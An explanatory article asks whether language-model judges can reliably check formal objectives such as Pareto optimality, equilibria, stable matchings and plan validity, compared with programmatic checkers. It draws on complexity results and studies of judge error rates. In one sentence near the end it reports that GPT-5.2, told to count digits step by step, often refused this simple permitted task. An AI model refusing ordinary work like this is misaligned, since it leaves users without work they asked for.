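# Can language model judges reliably check formal objectives by reasoning in words?

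## What does it mean for a language model to check a formal objective?

Language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write new text in reply to a request. Developers and researchers now also use them to grade. A model judge, or LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), is a language model that receives some output, usually from another AI system, and returns a verdict on it. The practice spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures of text quality work poorly on open-ended answers.

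A formal objective is a criterion with an exact standard, so whether it is met follows from the facts and a definition. Examples are whether a rota keeps every driver under the legal limit of hours, and whether two negotiators missed a deal that both would have preferred. Much of what model judges grade has no such standard, and reasonable people differ on whether a summary is clear or a reply is polite. A program can often decide whether a formal objective is met. A language model will also give an answer after reasoning in words, but how often that answer is right is an empirical question.

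### How a model judge works

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), treats a judge as a function. The function takes the item being evaluated, the criteria, the type of evaluation (one item alone, two side by side, or a whole list) and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result, an explanation and sometimes advice on how to improve the item.

In practice, the inputs are all text in one prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which tells the model to judge two assistants' answers impartially, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the answers' order and length. The model must first explain its judgment, then end with a fixed code that software can read, indicating the first answer, the second or a tie. If there are several criteria, the judge can apply them one at a time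 or all together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies them one at a time in its main runs, because a good impression on one criterion tends to affect the grades on the others.

The explanation and the verdict are one continuous piece of text. If the explanation contains a multiplication, the model produced the product in the same way as it produced the words around it, and no calculator stood behind it. Reaching a verdict like this, by reasoning in text without running code or a solver, is verbal checking. (Some judges can run code, and then much depends on the code they write.)

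### How a programmatic checker works

A programmatic checker is a program that computes a verdict from structured data. Someone first writes a specification, which states what the program should test, and the program applies that test to every input in the same way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end the conversation by saying it has booked the flight, but the checker's verdict depends on whether the reservation is in the database.

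Anthropic lists code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer comes in an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle free-form text and nuance, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human verdicts. As an example of this brittleness, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had pairs of agents bargain in free conversation and used a keyword search to detect agreement. In one batch of 30 negotiations, the search counted three failures, but the transcripts showed that two of them were real agreements. One agent had never used the word ACCEPT, and another had put it on the same line as the numbers. The rule for scoring a deal was fine, but the program had failed to find these two deals in the text.

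### Which objectives are formal

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the work of model judges into subjective and objective judgement. In subjective judgement, no true answer exists, and the model rates qualities such as usefulness or creativity. In objective judgement, the model compares a response with a known correct answer. Checking a formal objective is a kind of objective judgement, but it needs no answer key. For example, thousands of different timetables may satisfy the same rules, and those rules determine whether each timetable is valid.

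Real tasks mix formal objectives with ones that require interpretation. Anthropic sketches a test for a customer-service agent handling a refund. A language model with a written rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy, while code checks whether the refund went through and was at most $100. Whether the refund was reasonable is a matter of interpretation until someone writes down the limit. After that, checking it only requires comparing two numbers.

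Five formal objectives recur in the research on this subject.

| Objective | It holds when | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No feasible alternative makes someone better off and no one worse off | Ann has the tea, Ben has the coffee, and each would rather have the other drink |
| Nash equilibrium | No player gains by changing strategy alone | Two shops keep prices high, and either would earn more by undercutting the other |
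| Stable matching | There is no blocking pair, meaning two agents who each prefer the other to their assigned partner | A doctor and a hospital would both drop their assigned partners for each other |
| Valid plan | Each action is possible when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end | A robot goes through the door in step 2 and unlocks it in step 3 |
| Constraint satisfaction | The chosen values obey every rule at once | Physics and chemistry exams both start at nine, and one pupil takes both |

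A Nash equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome, though the everyday sense of "equilibrium" can suggest a good result. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game, each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is not Pareto optimal, since mutual cooperation would give both players more.

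All five definitions also contain a "no" or an "every". One counterexample shows that the objective fails, but showing that it holds means ruling out every possible counterexample. The number of candidates can be very large, so some of these checks take far more work than others.

### Two agents and two goods

Albayaydh and Zhao use a bargaining problem small enough to work through in full. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B, in any fractions they like. Agent 1 values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1. Agent 2 has the reverse values. If they split both goods equally, each gets a total value of 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150. If agent 1 takes all of A and agent 2 takes all of B, each gets 200. Both agents do better under the second division, so the equal split is not Pareto optimal.

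It is possible to say exactly which divisions are. Let agent 1 hold x units of A and y units of B, with agent 2 holding the rest. Their utilities are

u₁ = 2x + y

u₂ = (100 − x) + 2(100 − y) = 300 − x − 2y

Suppose agent 1 has some of B but not all of A. Then agent 1 can trade a little B for the same amount of A. For each unit traded, each agent gives up something worth 1 to it and receives something worth 2, so both gain and the original division was not Pareto optimal.

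Now suppose agent 1 already has all of A. The weighted sum 2u₁ + u₂ comes to 300 + 3x, which cannot exceed 600 and equals 600 when x = 100. An alternative that helped one agent and hurt neither would push this sum above 600, so there is no such alternative. If agent 1 has none of B, the same argument works with u₁ + 2u₂, which comes to 600 − 3y and is at its maximum when y = 0. A division is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when agent 1 holds all of A or none of B, and the check fits on one line:

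```python
def pareto_optimal(x, y): return x == 100 or y == 0
```

For the equal split, `pareto_optimal(50, 50)` returns `False`.

Compare a verbal argument about the same division:

> Each agent receives half of each good and has a utility of 150. Giving agent 1 more of A would take A away from agent 2, who values it too. Giving agent 2 more of B would take B away from agent 1. Any change helps one agent at the other's expense, so the allocation is Pareto optimal.

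Every sentence before the last is true, and nothing in the wording shows that the last is mistaken. The earlier sentences cover only moving one good at a time, but the last is about any change at all, and the trade that refutes it moves both goods at once.

The equal split is envy-free, meaning that neither agent would prefer the other's share, and a reader can mistake this for Pareto optimality. Giving everything to agent 1 is as unfair as a division can be, with utilities of 300 and 0, but it is Pareto optimal because any change in agent 2's favour lowers agent 1's utility. A judge that treats fairness as Pareto optimality gets both cases wrong. Albayaydh and Zhao chose the numbers so that the fair-looking division would be inefficient. In their trials, two Llama models bargaining in free conversation reached deals worth on average 75% and 76% of the greatest possible total, about the same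 as the 75% from an equal split.

Words can be precise enough for the job. The derivation above uses words and a few symbols, and a model judge could write it. But the program carries out its test every time it runs, while a verbal check covers only the alternatives that the model happened to write down. The model can still reach a confident conclusion when the decisive alternative is missing.

### Witnesses and soundness

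Some verdicts can be supported by a witness, a concrete object that proves a claim and that anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it. For example, the division with 200 for each agent is a witness that the equal split is not Pareto optimal, and confirming it takes a few multiplications. A judge that supplies this division has proved the claim, even if the rest of its explanation is muddled.

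A verdict that a division is Pareto optimal also has a witness, though it is harder to find. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) shows that a division of divisible goods is Pareto optimal if and only if there are positive weights, one per agent, such that every good goes only to agents whose weighted value for it is highest. The multipliers in the derivation, 2 for one agent and 1 for the other, are such weights. Given these weights, which Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi call a certificate, a reader can check the verdict by comparing the agents' weighted values for each good, rather than relying on the judge's assurance that no better division exists.

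Computer scientists have built software around this idea. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) describes programs that return a witness with every answer, so that a simpler program can check the answer. Its introductory example is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program reports that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6, and gives the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 as its witness. A user can check this without knowing how the program found the answer, by confirming that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger.

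A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates its specification. Soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful, since a program that rejects everything is sound. Soundness also needs to be proved, because checkers can have bugs. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, includes a routine that pairs up points in a network, where each pair must be joined by a link. The description and code of the routine fill 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove that checker correct, they discovered that it never tested whether the proposed pairs were links in the network.

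The specification can also describe the wrong property. Albayaydh and Zhao score deals by total utility as a share of the maximum, 400. The equal split and the division that gives everything to agent 1 both total 300 and score 75%, but only the second is Pareto optimal. The scoring program computes total utility correctly, so anyone who read its output as a test of Pareto optimality would be misinterpreting it.

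### Two kinds of error

A judge can accept an output that fails the objective (a false acceptance) or reject one that meets it (a false rejection). Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, combines both kinds of error, so it is a poor measure of false acceptances when most outputs meet the objective.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contain a violation. The last row below adds a hypothetical judge that passes every output.

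| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | Good outputs rejected (of 917) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 75% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 92% | 50% |

The useless judge has the highest accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues recommend, averages the share of violations caught and the share of good outputs passed. It ranks the three judges sensibly but still gives both errors equal weight. Anyone using a judge to stop bad outputs needs to see the two rates separately, because a false acceptance lets through a broken plan, while a false rejection may require only a second attempt.

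Real judges have come close to the bottom row. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs, with human experts supplying the true labels. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would still be about 91% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid, for an accuracy of roughly 82%. A team choosing its judge by accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that caught the most invalid feedback. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and feedback quality is a looser criterion than any in the table of objectives above.

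Whether code is correct is closer to a formal objective, and judges show a similar tilt toward passing it. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studies panels of model judges voting on programs, 80.4% of which were correct. Outside the close votes, where both kinds of error were more common, the judges passed 39.1% of the wrong programs and failed 7.5% of the correct ones. Across judges, accuracy and rejection rate had a correlation of −0.99, so judges that rejected fewer programs looked more accurate.

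The same errors distort any overall score that a judge reports. If a judge falsely accepts 30% of bad outputs and falsely rejects 10% of good ones, and half the outputs are good, it will pass 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of them. If 90% are good, it will pass 84%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct the score using the same two error rates. The corrected score is a fraction. Its numerator is the pass rate plus the share of bad outputs that the judge correctly rejects, minus 1. Its denominator is that same share plus the share of good outputs that the judge correctly accepts, minus 1. In the first example, this gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, the true share of good outputs.

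The correction needs a sample of outputs whose true status is known. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 such outputs. They have people label the sample, but a programmatic checker can do this when the objective is formal. However, the correction fixes only the average. It doesn't identify which accepted outputs were bad, and an overseer who must approve or block a particular deal needs that information.

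## How much work does each kind of check take?

Even with the same method, a check can take a model judge far more work than it takes a program. A laptop can compare 59,049 alternatives in well under a second. A judge that reasons in words has to write out each comparison or skip it, and at twenty words each, writing them all out would take more than a million words. The length of a full check therefore matters far more for a judge than for a program, and it varies greatly between formal objectives.

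### Checks with a short list of steps

Checking whether a solution satisfies its constraints takes a single pass. The judge reads each rule, looks up the relevant values and tests them, and no test depends on the result of another. One rule can require many tests. For example, "No pupil has two exams at once" takes 200 tests in a school of 200 pupils.

Checking a plan also takes one pass, but the judge has to follow the order of the actions, because each one can change the facts that later ones rely on. Suppose a plan tells a robot to pick up a key, unlock a door, put the key down, go through the door and lock it from the other side. Each step looks reasonable next to its neighbours, but the last is impossible because the key is still on the floor of the first room. To notice this, the judge has to track the robot, the key and the lock through every action.

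When a matching assigns n doctors to n hospitals with one post each, a judge checking its stability has n² − n pairs that might be blocking pairs, which is every possible pair except the n actual matches. That is 90 pairs when n is 10 and 2,450 when n is 50. The judge can sometimes skip many of them, since a doctor who has her first choice can't belong to a blocking pair. In the worst case, though, no method does much better than asking about every pair. *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (2014) proves that if the participants each know only their own preferences, verifying stability requires them to exchange an amount of information proportional to n².

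A pure Nash equilibrium, in which every player picks one definite action, is much quicker to check than the size of the game suggests. Five players with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible outcomes, so a full payoff table has 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 entries. But the judge only has to compare each player's payoff with what that player would get from each of their three other actions while everyone else's action stays fixed. This takes 5 × 3 = 15 comparisons and uses 20 of the 5,120 payoffs, though much of the difficulty for a judge is finding the right 20.

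Players can also randomise between actions. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* that it is still enough to test switches to a single action, because the expected payoff of a random mix is an average of the payoffs of its actions and so can't exceed the best of them. But the check takes much more arithmetic. If all five players mix all four actions, the expected payoff of any one action is an average over 4⁴ = 256 combinations of the other players' choices, and the check uses all 5,120 entries.

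A failed equilibrium can fail by a little or a lot. Exploitability measures this as the most that any player can gain by deviating alone:

exploitability = the largest value, over all players and all their actions, of (payoff after switching to that action − current payoff)

Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, it is 3 − 2 = 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Schoenebeck and Vadhan call a set of strategies an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε, that is, if its exploitability is at most ε.

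Their example of a randomised equilibrium is a coin game. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 point if the coins match, and the second wins 1 point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. If the second player shows heads 51% of the time, the first can raise its average from 0.5 to 0.51 by always showing heads, so the exploitability is 0.01. A yes-or-no check gives the same verdict here as it would for a much larger failure.

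### Pareto optimality of goods that can't be split

There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to divide ten indivisible goods among three agents, and any of these might be the better alternative that shows a given division isn't Pareto optimal. With twenty goods, there are about 3.5 billion ways.

*Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (Aziz, Biró and colleagues, 2016) contains a smaller example, with five goods and therefore 243 divisions. The agents' utilities are additive, meaning the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods.

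| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Agent 1 starts with goods 2 and 4, agent 2 with good 1, and agent 3 with goods 3 and 5. Their totals are 10, 10 and 6. If agent 1 swaps good 4 for agent 3's good 3, their totals rise to 12 and 9. This one swap proves that the starting division is not Pareto optimal.

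The division after the swap is Pareto optimal, but proving this requires showing that none of the other 242 divisions improves on it. Only two cases need checking, because agent 2 needs either good 1 or at least three of the other goods to keep its value of 10.

- If agent 2 has good 1, agent 1 can reach 12 only with goods 2 and 3. Agent 3 then needs both of the remaining goods to reach 9, which is the division after the swap.
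- If agent 2 has three or more of the others instead, at most two goods remain. Agent 3 needs both to reach 9, and agent 1 gets nothing.

The figure of 59,049 is for brute force, and a good argument can be much shorter. Aziz and colleagues also identify three types of problem that a program can always solve quickly: those where each agent holds a single good, those where agents use only two different values, and those with few agents and small whole-number values. In the third type, many divisions produce the same totals, so the program can treat them as one.

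### One witness, or every alternative

A judge needs the full check only to confirm a universal claim, such as "there is no blocking pair". One example is enough to confirm an existence claim, such as "there is a blocking pair".

| Claim that one witness settles | What the opposite claim must cover |
|---|---|
| The timetable breaks a rule | Every rule |
| The plan fails | Every action, and the goal |
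| The matching is unstable | All n² − n unmatched pairs |
| The strategies are not an equilibrium | Every alternative action of every player |
| The division is not Pareto optimal | Every other division |
| Some timetable obeys all the rules | Every possible timetable |

The list in the right-hand column is short enough to go through in the first four rows. It grows exponentially in the last two, so each additional good or exam multiplies its length.

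Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this distinction precise. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a program can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a witness. "Is this division Pareto optimal?" belongs to coNP, since a better division is a witness for "no". The hardest questions in each class are called complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them, and one exists only if every question in NP can be answered in polynomial time (P = NP), which most researchers doubt.

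The standard example of an NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Stephen Cook proved it NP-complete in 1971. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete. A formula with 30 variables has 2³⁰ possible assignments, just over a billion. One assignment that works proves the formula satisfiable, but a judge that declares a set of constraints impossible to meet is making a claim about every possible assignment.

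*Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems* (de Keijzer, 2008) gives the original proof that checking Pareto optimality is computationally hard when utilities are additive. The proof converts any formula of a certain standard form into a division of goods that is Pareto optimal exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a fast test for Pareto optimality would also be a fast test for unsatisfiability. Aziz and colleagues, building on a result by Bouveret and Lang, show that the problem is coNP-complete even with two agents.

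A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Ann owns a painting, and Ben owns five books that both of them value at 12, 19, 23, 34 and 41. Ann values the painting at 65 and Ben at 65.5. The only trade that could help is the painting for some of the books. Ann needs books worth at least 65, and Ben will give up at most 65.5, so the books must add up to exactly 65. The books worth 12, 19 and 34 do. With that trade, Ben gains half a point and Ann loses nothing, so the original division was not Pareto optimal.

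If both values of the painting rise by one, to 66 and 66.5, no set of books adds up to 66, and the division becomes Pareto optimal, the opposite verdict on an almost identical problem. Five books allow only 32 sets, but each extra book doubles the number. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) uses an exact trade of this kind to prove that the two-agent problem is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

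This second division is Pareto optimal, but the weights that certify Pareto optimality for divisible goods can't certify it. Ben keeps the books only if his weight is at least as large as Ann's. Ann keeps the painting only if her weight is larger than his, and no weights meet both conditions.

Checking an equilibrium can be easy or extremely hard, depending on how the game is described. With a full payoff table, the method that needed 15 comparisons above takes polynomial time. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) uses that method as one step in proving that deciding whether a game has any pure equilibrium is NP-complete when the game's description is compact, for example when each player's table lists only the few others who affect it. Finding an equilibrium in randomised strategies is also hard. Attias, Dagan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*,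 note that the known exact methods for two players take time exponential in the number of strategies. A judge that receives a proposed equilibrium does not have to search for one.

In games that unfold over many rounds, even checking an equilibrium can be hard. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies games in which players act in a changing environment, possibly at the same time, and each tries to reach a goal before a deadline. A player who deviates can react to everything that has happened so far, so there is no short list of alternative actions to check. Verifying a Nash equilibrium in these games is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and that provably no polynomial-time method exists. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must meet a stricter condition, remaining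 an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, but it is probably easier to verify because the check needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

All of these are statements about the worst case as problems grow. They don't make a division of ten goods hard for a program.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge does write out every comparison, and gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the rest. The first is right with probability 1 − e, the first two are both right with probability (1 − e)², and all k are right with probability

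(1 − e)^k

With e = 0.1%, or one error in a thousand, this gives:

| Check | Comparisons (k) | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium, 5 players with 4 actions | 15 | 99% |
| Stable matching, n = 10 | 90 | 91% |
| Stable matching, n = 50 | 2,450 | 9% |

The judge would need an error rate of about one in 27,000 to be as reliable on the larger matching as on the smaller one.

A judge's errors are often not independent. If it misreads which hospital a doctor has, it may get all 49 of that doctor's comparisons wrong. Suppose all errors were of this kind, and each of the 50 doctors had a 0.1% chance of being misread. The average error rate per comparison would still be 0.1%, but the chance of an error-free check would be 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, instead of the 9% for independent errors. Clustering makes an error-free check more likely, but a check that fails tends to contain more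 errors.

In a plan, one mistake about the state can spoil every later step. The formula still holds, because it uses only the chance of a first mistake at each step, given that every earlier step was right. But that chance must stay the same from step to step. The formula overestimates the judge's reliability if the judge becomes less accurate as its text grows longer, and underestimates it if the judge goes back and corrects its mistakes.

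An error also doesn't always change the verdict. In the five-good example, Aziz and colleagues give agent 1's starting total as 12, although 8 + 2 is 10. They still correctly conclude that the division isn't Pareto optimal.

A judge that made every comparison needed to check a matching, with occasional errors, would be far too strict. At an error rate of 0.1% per comparison, it would reject a stable matching 91% of the time, because one false alarm among the 2,450 comparisons is enough. It would accept a matching with exactly one blocking pair less than 0.1% of the time, because it would have to miss that pair and raise no false alarm elsewhere. The judges of code and feedback described earlier, however, were mostly too lenient. Those were different tasks, but leniency is what one would expect from judges that skip comparisons and accept when they have found nothing wrong.

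Skipping is what makes near-misses the hard cases. Suppose a judge examines 200 of the 2,450 pairs, chosen at random, and makes no errors on them. The chance that it finds a blocking pair depends on how many there are:

- With 50 blocking pairs, it finds at least one about 99% of the time.
- With 10, it finds one about 57% of the time.
- With a single blocking pair, it finds it 8% of the time.

This judge would look excellent on a test set full of badly unstable matchings. A near-miss can also come from a small margin, as with the painting and the books, where a judge that rounds or estimates will miss the difference between 65 and 66. Both kinds of near-miss are likely when a capable agent produced the output, because such an agent has usually removed the obvious faults.

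### How many written steps a transformer needs

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses a fixed number of layers to compute each token, however hard the question is. To carry out a longer sequence of operations, it must write out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and read them back.

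*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that written reasoning steps add little to what a transformer can solve when their number is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and add more when it is proportional to the length itself. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time, so a chain of polynomial length is not enough for every Pareto or unsatisfiability check unless P = NP. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit (a network of simple logical operations) of size T can solve.

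Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that raising the number of steps from r to r^(1+ε) always lets a chain of thought solve new problems, for any ε above zero and any reasonable r that is at least the length of the input. So no single budget, such as the square of the input's length, is enough for every problem that a longer chain could solve.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what a transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought. Their test problem, which is close to tracking the state of a plan, is to work out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers trained to write the running result after each item were right at every length tested, up to 128 items. When He and colleagues erased the chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.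 They also prove that this must happen to any transformer on sufficiently long inputs, however it was trained.

Some plans are not sequential in this strict sense. Each action in the robot's plan sets a fact, so the state of the lock depends only on the last action that touched it, and a judge can look that action up. Swapping the contents of two cups is different, because the result depends on what earlier swaps left in them. The comparisons needed to check a matching or a pure equilibrium don't depend on one another. The work comes from how many there are, and the theorems about sequential computation don't by themselves imply that a judge must write them all down.

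*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for several other problems, including multiplication and deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. The proof covers the worst case, in a simplified transformer where each attention head (the component that looks back at earlier text) reads only one position at a time. It is an open question whether other kinds of transformer could learn in practice to solve these problems with shorter chains.

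None of this guarantees that a trained model will carry out a check correctly. The positive theorems show that a transformer with suitable internal settings exists, but training may not find those settings. The negative theorems also have limits. The one by He and colleagues applies only to long inputs and a model that answers without the content of its chain. The minimum lengths that Amiri and colleagues prove are for the worst case, so a shorter chain may be enough for typical inputs.

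In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, with and without its internal reasoning. One task was to decide whether a list of up to 101 digits had more ones than zeros. With internal reasoning on, the model was almost always right, and the length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list. With internal reasoning off, the model was told to count the ones step by step in its answer. Although this method was simple, the model often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total.

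## Can models tell whether an outcome is Pareto optimal, stable or an equilibrium?

*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025) directly tested whether seven language models could tell if a finished matching was stable, comparing their verdicts with the correct answers. The evidence on Pareto optimality and equilibrium is less direct. Much of it comes from researchers who needed to know whether an outcome was efficient and used a program to check.

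### Judging whether a matching is stable

Hosseini and colleagues generated 300 markets, 100 each with 10, 20 and 50 participants on each side. In half of them, every participant ranked the other side at random. In the other half, everyone on one side had the same ranking, as when all hospitals rank doctors by the same exam. A market with a shared ranking has exactly one stable matching, while a random market can have many.

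For each question, a model read all the rankings and a complete matching, and answered yes or no to whether the matching was stable. There were four kinds of matching:

- a random pairing, which usually has many blocking pairs
- a near-miss with exactly one blocking pair, made by swapping two partners in a stable matching
- the stable matching that is best for one chosen side of the market
- the stable matching that is worst for that side

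The table shows the share of correct verdicts and the results of two other tasks from the same study. In one, the models answered single questions about the rankings, such as whether a participant prefers one candidate to another. In the other, they had to produce a stable matching.

| Model | Stability verdicts correct | Single questions correct | Stable matchings produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.8% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
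| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 58.4% | 58.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 75.0% | 96.9% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77.0% | 88.7% | 26.2% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 96.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 92.4% | 99.7% | 68.3% |

The first two are basic models, and the other five were trained to reason at length before answering. The basic models' verdicts were nearly useless. The test had 1,050 questions, which is consistent with two unstable matchings for each of the 300 markets, two stable ones for each random market and one for each market with a shared ranking. If so, 600 of the matchings were unstable, and Llama-3.3-70B scored slightly below the 57% that a judge would get by always answering "unstable".

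Hosseini and colleagues report that the basic models correctly classified roughly 80% of the unstable matchings and 20% of the stable ones. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 50%, which is what a judge would score by always giving the same answer. The researchers read the basic models' answers and found that the models often reported blocking pairs that did not exist, largely because they had misread the rankings.

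This is the opposite of the leniency other judges showed towards code and feedback. It resembles the over-strict judge described earlier, which gives a wrong verdict after a single false alarm.

The reasoning models did very well on random pairings and much worse on matchings with one blocking pair or none. Random pairings are easy to reject because most participants belong to at least one blocking pair, on average 77% in the smallest markets and 95% in the largest. A judge could usually find a blocking pair by checking a single participant. In a matching with 50 participants on each side and only one blocking pair, just 2 of the 100 participants belong to it.

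The overall scores therefore overstate how well these models would do as overseers, because a judge that checks a competent agent's work will mostly see matchings like the 750 that were not random pairings. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave 80 wrong verdicts. If it was right about all 300 random pairings, its error rate on the other 750 matchings was 10.7%. The same calculation gives 18.7% for o3-mini.

### What a near-miss looks like

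The market below, from one of the study's sample prompts, is small enough to check by hand. Doctors and hospitals replace the original men and women, and each ranking runs from best to worst.

| Doctor | Ranking | Assigned | Hospital | Ranking | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | H5, H3, H4, H2, H1 | H4 | H1 | D3, D5, D4, D1, D2 | D5 |
| D2 | H2, H3, H5, H1, H4 | H5 | H2 | D1, D3, D4, D5, D2 | D4 |
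| D3 | H5, H3, H1, H4, H2 | H3 | H3 | D3, D2, D4, D1, D5 | D3 |
| D4 | H1, H3, H2, H5, H4 | H2 | H4 | D4, D2, D3, D5, D1 | D1 |
| D5 | H2, H3, H4, H1, H5 | H1 | H5 | D2, D4, D5, D1, D3 | D2 |

Hospitals H3 and H5 have their first choices, so neither can belong to a blocking pair. That leaves four cases in which a doctor would like to move:

- D2 would prefer H2, but H2 ranks D2 last.
- D4 would prefer H1, but H1 would rather keep D5.
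- D5 would prefer H2, but H2 would rather keep D4.
- D5 would also prefer H4, and H4 would rather have D5 than D1.

D5 and H4 are the only blocking pair. They don't stand out because H4 is only D5's third choice and D5 is only H4's fourth. A judge that swapped the last two names in H4's ranking would conclude that the matching is stable.

Repairing the matching is harder than finding the fault. If D5 moves to H4 and D1 takes the vacant post at H1, D1 and H2 become a new blocking pair, because D1 prefers H2 to H1 and is H2's first choice. In this market, moving D1 to H2 and D4 to H1 then fixes the problem.

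Hosseini and colleagues also asked the models to repair unstable matchings, and in the largest markets the results were often worse than the originals. The nearly stable matchings started with 2% of participants in a blocking pair. In the complete matchings that the models returned, the average share was 15% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 44% for o3-mini. So a model may correctly identify a matching as unstable and still give bad advice on how to fix it.

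The study's appendix shows how easily a test can be misstated in words. Its pseudocode correctly detects instability by checking for a doctor and a hospital who both prefer each other to their current partners, but the sentence introducing it requires only that *either* of them does. Under that rule, a matching would count as stable only if every participant had its first choice.

### Reading a ranking and checking a matching

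Each single question tested one step of a stability check. A model had to name the participant at a given place in a ranking, compare candidates, or decide whether someone would leave a current partner for a new one. Gemini-2.5-Pro got 3 of the 900 questions wrong, compared with 80 of the 1,050 stability verdicts.

Errors that build up over many comparisons explain part of this gap. Qwen-QwQ-32B answered 99% of the single questions correctly in markets with 10 participants per side, but only 92% in markets with 50. A large market can require hundreds of correct answers in a row, and at 92% accuracy, with independent errors, the model would have only about an even chance of getting eight.

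But skill at single questions doesn't determine how well a model checks a whole matching. Qwen-QwQ-32B did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on the single questions, but its stability verdicts were 13 percentage points less accurate. A full check also requires the judge to track which pairs it has covered, avoid stopping early and draw the right conclusion at the end, none of which the single questions test.

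How often a model produces a stable matching isn't a good measure of how well it judges stability either. DeepSeek-R1 produced a stable matching 64% of the time and judged stability correctly 88% of the time. These percentages can't be compared directly, because guessing almost never produces a stable matching but gets a yes-or-no verdict right about half the time.

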